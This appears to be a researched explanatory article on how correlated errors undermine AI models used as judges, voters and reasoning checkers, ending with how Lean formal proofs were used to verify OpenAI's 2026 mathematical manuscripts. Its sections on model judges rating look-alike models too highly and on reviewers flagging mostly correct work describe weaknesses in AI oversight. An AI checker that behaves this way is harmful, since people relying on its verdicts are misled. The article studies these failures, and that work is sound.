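When models judge whether a claim is true, there is only one way to be wrong about it, so two wrong verdicts always match. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study false agreement, where two models both accept a false claim. Its rate among false claims is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

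Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model repeats every error of the better one. At 2.5%, the weaker model repeats half of the better model's errors, so those errors go unnoticed.

The team tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. They compared the models' yes-or-no text answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, two models wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the text answers. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

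Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. The team found a partial way around this by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself. If two models both accept the same pair, they share an error, which the team can detect without knowing which claim is false.

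This test misses what the team calls shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the test detects 6 shared errors and misses 4. In the experiments, after the team corrected for a tendency to answer yes, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in text answers, depending on the set of claims. It detects the least when the models rarely contradict themselves, and people would most want to use such models as checkers. The team proves that no one can work out the number of shared flips from unlabelled verdicts alone, because two consistent models that are both wrong look the same as two that are both right.

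Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families does very little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing across families has so little effect because about half of false agreement comes from the first term of the formula, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it for a particular pair is more useful than checking that the models have different makers. These results are for fixed claims from existing datasets. The team suspects that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

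### Larger panels

Asking more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. For each item, 100 people had already given their answer, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones: k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, any number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

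On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Some items were ambiguous, which makes the human majority an unreliable standard. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

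The best single judge roughly tied with the panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Manrique and colleagues found the same on questions about Colombian law, where the best model alone was right on 90.5% and a majority vote of 15 models on 84.3%. Josef Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, a majority vote did 10 points worse on average than the best member of the trio, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

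A vote among different models of about equal ability beat repeated attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, although the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing models for their differences also seems to help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, against 15.4 for comparison panels that answered as many questions. When four of the five members had to agree, there was no clear difference.

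A vote also can't produce an answer that none of its members gave. Chen expresses this as a limit. If every model gets the same questions wrong, and those questions make up a share β of the total, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Bradley's experience suggests that a few of those 17 may have faulty answer keys.

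The correlations between pairs of models don't determine this limit. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, A to D. If the first fails A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D, every pair shares one failure and all three fail A. If the third fails B and C instead, every pair still shares one failure, but the three never all fail the same question. On MATH-500, predicting the limit from the pairwise correlations gave 2.3%, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A panel can therefore look more diverse in a table of correlations than it is on the hardest questions.

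The limit seldom constrains a vote, though. In the Colombian law test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, 14 points more than the majority vote. But without an answer key, nobody could tell which model was right. For the same reason, the advice to use the best single model only helps people who have some questions with known answers to test the models on.

### Bias in model judges

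Shared errors also distort the grades models give each other. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, since it marked their correct answers wrong when they differed from its own. The team recommends checking each pair of judge and graded model against known answers.

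Using a judge from another company only partly solves this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers on a multiple-choice version resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Judges may also prefer their own work. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports this preference in five of the six judges tested.

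A different kind of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed, which may explain part of the overlap.

Judges can also identify a mistake without deducting enough marks for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), in which models grade mathematics solutions written by people, describes judges that are too generous when a solution looks plausible or ends with the right result. In two of its published cases, the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too many marks. People who grade reasoning chains this way would therefore benefit from reading the judge's comments as well as its scores.

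### When agreement still helps

Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. An editor with limited expert hours could reasonably send experts most of the disputed claims and only a random sample of the agreed ones. The sample is necessary because any errors the models share will be among the agreed claims.

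The editor can find more errors by checking the agreed claims that came closest to being rejected than by checking a purely random sample. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. Of the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the agreed claims. This method requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have.

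Consensus is also good at finding mistakes in answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered "correctly" and found two wrong keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* lists 134 image questions, out of 1,500, on which the models agreed with each other but not with the key. In both cases the models only flag questions and a person decides whether the key is wrong, so an error the models share wastes a few minutes of that person's time. If agreement is used as an automatic filter instead, a shared error ends up in the encyclopedia.

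Agreement among a model's own answers can also save computing. Ding simulated a rule that stops asking a model once its answers have settled. The rule used 60% fewer attempts than always making 50, with no more errors. But on GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Asking models to reconsider doesn't seem to fix the wrong answers they agree on. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight generated answers all agreed. On three tests, between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Adding retrieved documents that argued against the answer worked better, overturning 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

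## Finding the wrong step in a long chain

Two models that agree on a right answer may both have derived it wrongly. Suppose somebody asks how small the Sun would have to become to trap its own light, and a model writes three steps:

1. Light with mass m and speed c has kinetic energy ½mc².
2. To escape from a star of mass M and radius r, it needs the energy GMm/r, where G is the gravitational constant.
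3. The star traps light once it is so small that the two are equal, so r = 2GM/c², or about 3 kilometres for the Sun.

The answer is right and matches general relativity's formula for the radius of a black hole. But the first two steps are false, because Newton's formula for kinetic energy doesn't apply to light and his law of gravity isn't accurate this close to a black hole. The two errors cancel exactly. If a checker accepts the chain because its answer is right, readers will learn that light moves away from the star, slows down and falls back, when it can't move outward at all.

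In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude look for flaws in about 2,000 solutions by a small mathematics model. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the solutions with a right answer. One problem asked how many weighings it takes to find the fake among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model weighed the two lighter coins against the two heavier ones and drew conclusions from the tilt, although the balance would tilt even if every coin were genuine. It still gave the right number of weighings. The model is old and Claude may have been too strict, so the 26% is only a rough guide to how often current models make such errors.

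### Grading answers and grading steps

Outcome grading scores a chain only by its final answer. Ye and colleagues describe the weakness of this method with a formula. If a share α of chains is sound and always reaches the right answer, and each unsound chain reaches it by luck with probability ε, the share of right answers is α + ε(1 − α). When α is 60% and ε is 50%, 80% of the answers are right, but a quarter of those right answers come from unsound chains.

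The alternative is to grade every step. A program can do this for a formal proof, but few scientific explanations are written that way, so a person or a model has to do it. The usual tool is a process reward model, which uses the problem and the steps so far to estimate the probability that the latest step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, made the approach popular. They had people label the steps of model-written solutions and trained a model on the labels. According to Ye and colleagues, this model was much better at picking the best of several solutions than a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

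During training, the model gives each step a score r. The penalty is −log r if the step is labeled right and −log(1 − r) if it is labeled wrong, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 for a right step and 2.3 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

Human labels are expensive, so many later process reward models learned from automatic ones. The software takes a chain up to a given step, has a model finish it several times, and marks the step as correct if at least one attempt reaches the known answer. This measures whether a model can still reach the answer after the step, not whether the step is correct. The label therefore depends partly on the model's ability, since a strong model may repair a wrong step and a weak one may go wrong after a correct step. In the black-hole derivation, a model that continues from either false step will probably arrive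 at 2GM/c², so both steps would be marked as correct.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such labels matched human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which model finished the chains. The team then used another model to find attempts that reached the answer only by correcting the step in question, and stopped counting those in the step's favour. This raised the match to only 67% to 71%.

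Process reward models have also been less useful for picking answers than Lightman's result suggested. When Xie and colleagues used them to choose among eight solutions to each problem, the best reward model got 76.1% of the problems right, compared with 75.8% for a majority vote. Perfect selection would have reached 81.8%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

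Step scores can help clean up a collection of chains, but only modestly. Ye and colleagues ranked the solutions with right answers by average step score and threw out the lower half. That removed 66% of the flawed solutions, compared with the roughly 50% that throwing out half at random would have removed. The share of flawed solutions among the rest fell from 26% to about 18%.

### The standard test

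Chujie Zheng and colleagues built the best-known test of step checking, *ProcessBench* (2025), from mathematics solutions that experts had read step by step. A checker has to return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. It doesn't have to judge later steps, because it is often unclear how to label them. For example, step 3 of the black-hole derivation has correct algebra and a true result but rests on two false premises, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is right.

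The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the percentage of flawed chains in which the checker identifies the exact step containing the error, and b is the percentage of sound chains for which it returns −1. F1 is low whenever either percentage is low. A checker that always returns −1 has a = 0 and b = 100, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50.

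Models have improved a lot on this test. GPT-4o, from 2024, averages 61.9 in Xie and colleagues' results. In *LSR-BEN*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 84.4 for Google's Gemini-3.8-flash and 80.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both with extended thinking on. Neither had special training in checking steps.

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to test whether this skill carries over from mathematics to other subjects. It contains 3,595 chains by 15 models, with an average of 13.7 steps. Physics, chemistry, biology and computer science have about 400 chains each, and the rest cover five kinds of logical reasoning. Roughly half of the chains contain an error. For each science chain, three annotators with a degree in the subject marked the first wrong step. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The team dropped about 15% of the chains, including those on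 which no two annotators agreed.

One annotator took about ten minutes per chain, which would come to 500,000 hours for a single chain per SciencePedia question. Among the models, Gemini-3.8-flash did best, with these results in the sciences (without extended thinking):

| Field | Most common kind of error | First wrong step found | Sound chains passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | faulty logic (39%) | 57% | 88% | 69.4 |
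| Physics | faulty logic (44%) | 55% | 88% | 67.6 |
| Biology | false background knowledge (44%) | 46% | 93% | 61.6 |
| Chemistry | miscalculation (47%) | 42% | 83% | 55.3 |

Even the best checker failed to name the first wrong step in about half of the flawed science chains. Extended thinking hardly helped that checker, though it raised GPT-5.5's physics score from 52.7 to 67.2. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher.

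The differences between fields seem to depend partly on which kinds of errors are common in each. Miscalculations are most common in chemistry, and the four best language models missed them more often than any other kind of error. These misses are less worrying because an ordinary program can redo a calculation. False background knowledge, the main problem in biology, is harder to deal with because checking it requires knowing the facts or looking them up.

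Process reward models generalized poorly to LSR-Ben. The best one averaged only 37.4 there, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Most of these models had been trained only on mathematics.

The scoring is stricter than a publisher needs. A checker gets no credit for naming a step before the true first error, but a publisher deciding only whether to hold back the chain would still hold it back. Across all nine subjects, Gemini-3.8-flash named the right step in 51% of the flawed chains and an earlier one in another 24%, so a publisher using it would have held back at least three quarters of them. With GPT-5.5, the publisher would have held back at least 82% of the flawed chains, but also 25% to 35% of the sound science chains, depending on the field, compared with 7% to 18% for Gemini. Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked.

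In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the right answer helps a checker identify bad steps. They used four small models and found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. So even if the answers in a collection like SciencePedia are right, the bad steps are probably not much easier to find.

### What becomes of a wrong step

Finding out how a wrong step affects the answer requires tracing which later steps rely on it. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *ReasoningFlow*. They split each chain into short steps, usually one sentence long, and had a model identify the earlier steps that each one draws on. This produced a map with arrows from earlier steps to later ones, each labeled with a relation such as "infer" for a deduction or "attack" for a correction. A model judge then marked the reasoning steps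 as right or wrong, looking only at the problem and the steps at most two arrows back.

The main results cover three reasoning models on AIME and GPQA, the mathematics and science tests from the previous section. On average, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to a final answer, 6.0% supported an answer that was still right, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The team checked 30 of the unconnected errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had abandoned that approach, and in 10 it had explicitly corrected the mistake. Three errors followed from an assumption the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant facts. In the remaining three, the map was missing a connection.

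Simply multiplying error rates therefore greatly overstates how often long chains fail, because it assumes that every wrong step leads to a wrong answer. If 1% of steps are wrong but only 14.4% of those lead to a wrong answer, each step has a 0.144% chance of ruining the answer, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 87% of the time instead of 37%. This helps explain how models can solve long problems while making many mistakes. The simple calculation is more accurate for models that don't go back over their work. With Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model, 63% of the wrong steps on AIME led to wrong answers.

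For a work that publishes its reasoning, the most important wrong steps are the 6.0% that occur in the middle of the argument for a right answer. Checking the answers removes the 14.4% in chains with wrong answers, and an editor can cut the abandoned attempts, which are often marked by a "Wait" or a fresh start. Neither measure removes an error like the use of Newton's formulas in the black-hole derivation. If 1% of the steps were wrong in a million chains of 100 steps, there would be a million wrong steps, including about 60,000 of this kind. The abandoned errors can also cause trouble if a model writes an article from the chain and copies a sentence without the later correction.

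The 6.0% is one of the less reliable figures, and the true value could easily be half or twice as high. It is an average over six combinations of model and test, which range from 3.3% to 9.8%. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 redraw the maps for DeepSeek-R1's AIME chains, the unconnected share stayed at about 89%, but the share used for a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The marking of steps was also imperfect. When people checked 153 steps that the judge had called wrong, they found 61% clearly wrong, 19% somewhat wrong, and no error in the other 20%.

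Models often comment on their own steps, for example with "that seems straightforward" or "but I am not sure", and these comments are an easy clue about where to look for the error. Steps with a positive comment were right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for those with an uncertain comment and 46% for those with a negative one.

A model's final answer may not depend on the steps it wrote. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of three small DeepSeek-R1 models as they solved school-level word problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the model never corrected the mistake and reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning, but still gave the right final answer. Memorised answers don't seem to explain this, because it also happened on new, unpublished problems that the team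 wrote. In chains without a planted mistake, a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer less than 2% of the time. Planted errors can therefore have quite different effects from natural ones, which is a problem for the many tests that rely on planted errors.

### False alarms

A checker that catches every error is of little use if it also objects to most correct work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites an example from *The Replication Trap* (Chelate and Heuer, 2026), in which model reviewers read statistical scripts with planted flaws. The reviewers found almost all the flaws but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

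Suppose such a reviewer reads 1,000 scripts, of which 10 are flawed, and catches all 10. If it also flags 17% of the correct scripts, it adds 168 false flags, which make up 94% of the total. At 50%, it adds 495 false flags, or 98% of the total. For even half of its flags to be right, it could flag only about 1% of the correct scripts. If 300 of the scripts were flawed and it caught them all, 72% of its flags would be right at the 17% rate. The same reviewer is therefore less useful when errors are rarer, and an encyclopedia with few errors needs a checker that very rarely flags correct material.

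*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gives similar figures for short programs. If 10% of the programs are defective, 35% or 59% of a reviewer's rejections are of correct code, depending on which of two sets of labels is treated as the truth. If 30% are defective, the figures are 12% and 27%. Asking for a second review doesn't help much, since it reversed only 28 of 167 rejections of correct programs.

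Reviewers of hardware designs have the same weakness. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict was the most effective remedy.

In Dong's own tests, the rate of false alarms depended heavily on the instructions. A GPT-5.6 model read each solution to a step of a scientific programming problem eight times, and a solution counted as flagged if any of the readings found a serious fault. When the instructions opened with the whole research problem, the model flagged 88% of the faulty solutions and 69% of the correct ones. Some of its complaints were that one step didn't solve the entire problem, which was true but irrelevant. When the instructions named the step instead, the model flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and 36% of the correct ones.

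Some apparent false alarms identify real errors that the tester missed. In another experiment, the model flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had constructed to be free of errors, and 8 of those 12 flags described real defects. Anyone measuring false alarms should therefore check whether each flag is correct before counting it.

On real research papers, false alarms look much rarer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve reviewing systems. The best one caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and another caught 81% in machine-learning papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the unaltered papers were false, with objections to the mathematics the main exception. This fits the calculation above, since an unaltered paper usually contains some real problems. But models helped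 decide which objections were false, and for mathematics the team used a component of its own reviewing system, one of the twelve tested.

Planted errors may also make reviewers look better than they are. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 well-designed research proposals, but only 1% after the testers inserted severe flaws. Models were still too lenient with the subtler flaws in proposals that were weak to begin with. A publisher testing a checker would do better to use errors that experts have found in the publisher's own chains.

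### Keeping the steps that several chains share

Ling and colleagues try to repair chains instead of grading them. In their method, CRAFT, a model solves a problem five times. They assume that correct steps recur across the five chains, while wrong ones tend to appear in only one. Software first finds terms shared by many steps and deletes steps whose wording is unusually far from those terms. A model then maps the logical links between the remaining steps, much as in ReasoningFlow, and the software removes links with too little support across the five chains. Finally, a model writes a new chain step by step, following what is left of the map in order.

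CRAFT gave the most accurate answers in seven of eight comparisons with twelve other approaches. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model GPT-5.4-nano got 63% right with CRAFT and 58% with a majority vote. CRAFT's chains were also much easier for a person to read and check, because they averaged about 7 steps on those problems, compared with 40 for the model's ordinary chains.

But comparing chains contributed less than the name "consensus reasoning" suggests. When the team gave the same procedure one chain instead of five, accuracy fell by at most 6 points, and in one case it rose slightly. Much of the benefit seems to come from rewriting the chain in an orderly way. There is also little direct evidence that the new steps are correct. The team scored them with automatic measures of fluency, grammar and consistency with the problem, and an invalid derivation can do well on all of these.

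Like every consensus filter, CRAFT can amplify an error when many of the chains share it, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge. All five chains come from the same model, so they may share errors. CRAFT may also delete a correct step because only one chain found it. If four chains derive the radius of a black hole from Newton's formulas and the fifth uses general relativity, CRAFT will probably discard the only valid derivation.

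## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how far formal proofs help in practice. A program can check such proofs step by step, but only some of the manuscripts came with them.

According to OpenAI's September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the unreleased model behind the manuscripts on 28 August. By 21 September the model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. For the October release, the company tried it on about 4,000 problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the papers fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI warned that some results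 without a formal proof could have issues, and promised to fix these quickly.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. This is a very large number of open problems to solve at once, but the model also failed on more than 3,600. If it had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of those, and OpenAI's screening had let through 1% of them, about 36 of the published results would be wrong. The real number may well be much lower, since the model probably gave up on many problems without offering a proof. This concern doesn't apply to formal proofs, which can be checked regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

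### Ten results in August

OpenAI had published a much smaller set of results on 1 August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An early version of its Astra model produced the ten results. People turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each result. Quartz reports that all ten problems had been open for at least a decade and that the formal proofs had no gaps.

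| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 10 | 372 groups (722 manuscripts) |
| Problems tried | not published | about 4,000 |
| Results with a complete formal proof | 10 | about 156 (42%) |
| Computing cost per result | about $200 | roughly $100 to $1,000 |

The October costs are a very rough estimate by Leech and colleagues. The October release was more open about failures than the August one, for which Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of failed attempts. But the August release was much easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements that a reader had to compare with the manuscripts. A few specialists could check that many, but the October release had hundreds.

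### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI's formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with the simplest possible example:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The theorem's name comes before the colon, its statement is between the colon and `:=`, and its proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity. The proof works because both sides of the statement come out the same when Lean computes them.

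Lean defines whole numbers by counting up from zero, so 1 is the number after 0 and 2 is the number after 1. It has two rules for addition. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after n to m gives the number after m + n. By these rules, 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0. Since 1 + 0 is 1, 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2. The two sides of 1 + 1 = 2 match, so Lean accepts the proof. If somebody changes the 2 to a 3, the sides no longer match and Lean rejects the proof.

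Most proofs are far too long to write out in such small steps, so people and AI systems use commands that search for the steps automatically. Bugs in these commands do little harm, because Lean turns their output into a complete proof and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions called axioms. In *Lean*, its chief architect, de Moura (2026), emphasises that people have to trust only a small part of the system and can export proofs to check them again with independent programs. If the kernel accepts a proof, it is therefore as reliable from an unreliable model as from a famous mathematician.

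Authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof while a project is unfinished. They can also add their own axioms, and an axiom that assumes the theorem makes the proof worthless. Software can easily find both. A tool called Comparator takes one file containing the statement and another containing the proof. According to its page on Reservoir, a Lean software directory, a pass guarantees that the proof is of that exact statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. OpenAI's repository includes files for Comparator, so a mathematician can read the short statement file and have the computer check the long proof.

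The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, the official kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check, which developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report. A slightly outdated independent checker accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude, working under heavy supervision, wrote one of them and proved it consistent. Kernel bugs are therefore a small worry for anyone who rechecks a proof with up-to-date versions of several kernels, and proving the wrong theorem is a much easier mistake to make.

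### Does the code state the right theorem?

Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version covers all "natural numbers" instead. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but can't accept a proof of it.

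Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would quickly discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which assumes that a number p is prime and equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but proves nothing about any prime, and anyone who reads only its name will think it proves much more.

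A person who knows Lean can spot these mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. Leech and colleagues praise OpenAI's formal version of a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The theorem rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so there is little room for a mistake.

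At the other extreme, Buzzard's Xena Project post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks several of the definitions. He also discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's 26 exceptional entries. At a minute per line, reading all the definitions once would take about 93 hours.

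Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense for many possible mistakes. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if the list contained one entry too many, the theorem would still be true and provable. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against errors that make a statement too strong, but hardly any evidence against errors that make it too weak.

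Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, and for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, only that it "goes with" a paper. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the code before some of the formal proofs were complete.

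Buzzard's post recommends asking four questions about any such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website: does the code state what the page states, does it run, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? Six kernels accepted all 26 files. This is only one small collection, but most of its problems were in the prose around the proofs, where 13 statements claimed more than the code proved. Eight theorems also relied on an axiom that the pages didn't list, and two files no longer ran under the newest version of Lean. The site's owners corrected everything.

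Running the code can also be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. He could confirm that it worked only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In principle anyone can rerun a formal proof, but most people would need a more powerful computer than their own to check this one.

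### The proof in the manuscript and the proof in the code

Even if the formal statement matches the manuscript's theorem exactly, the formal proof may differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. One is to find any proof of a given theorem that Lean accepts, perhaps with a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the written proof faithfully, including its definitions and intermediate results. A model working on the first task can repair a bad step or take another route, so the written argument may still be wrong even though the theorem is proved.

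The team shows that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result, in which the motion of a fluid breaks down after a finite time, doesn't correspond to its written proof. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the theorem itself. In a 2026 blog post, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts on formal proof see little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They say the Lean proof played a key role in establishing that the solution is correct.

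The black-hole derivation in the previous section had the same weakness, since its result was true but its argument didn't establish it. A researcher who only wants to use the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but a student who wants to learn why the theorem is true needs the written proof, which nobody has checked by computer.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. A mathematician can still compare one theorem with nine lines of code, and for most of OpenAI's papers that is the more urgent job.

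Papers also contain remarks that nobody formalizes, such as a comment that a method should work for other equations or that a bound is the best known. Readers may assume the check covers these too, but Comparator checks only the theorems somebody has listed.

Lean also can't be used to determine who had an idea first. Its kernel treats a theorem the same way whether or not the paper credits the person who came up with the method. The zeta function paper describes its contribution partly as making two existing methods work together, and only somebody who knows the literature can judge whether that is fair. Avigad and colleagues write that the Navier–Stokes announcement angered mathematicians partly because of concerns about where its ideas came from and who deserved credit. OpenAI committed to better citations and clearer exposition in future releases in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,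 its announcement of the October release.

### A wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error, +1 instead of −1, had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two other papers depended on. With the correct sign, the argument no longer met a condition of a theorem it relied on.

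The mistake concerned the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. These shapes often contain smaller shapes of the same kind. Each smaller shape has a class, a sort of algebraic record of how it sits inside the larger one. A class is called a Hodge class if it passes a test that the class of every smaller shape must pass. The conjecture says that every Hodge class comes from a smaller shape or a combination of them.

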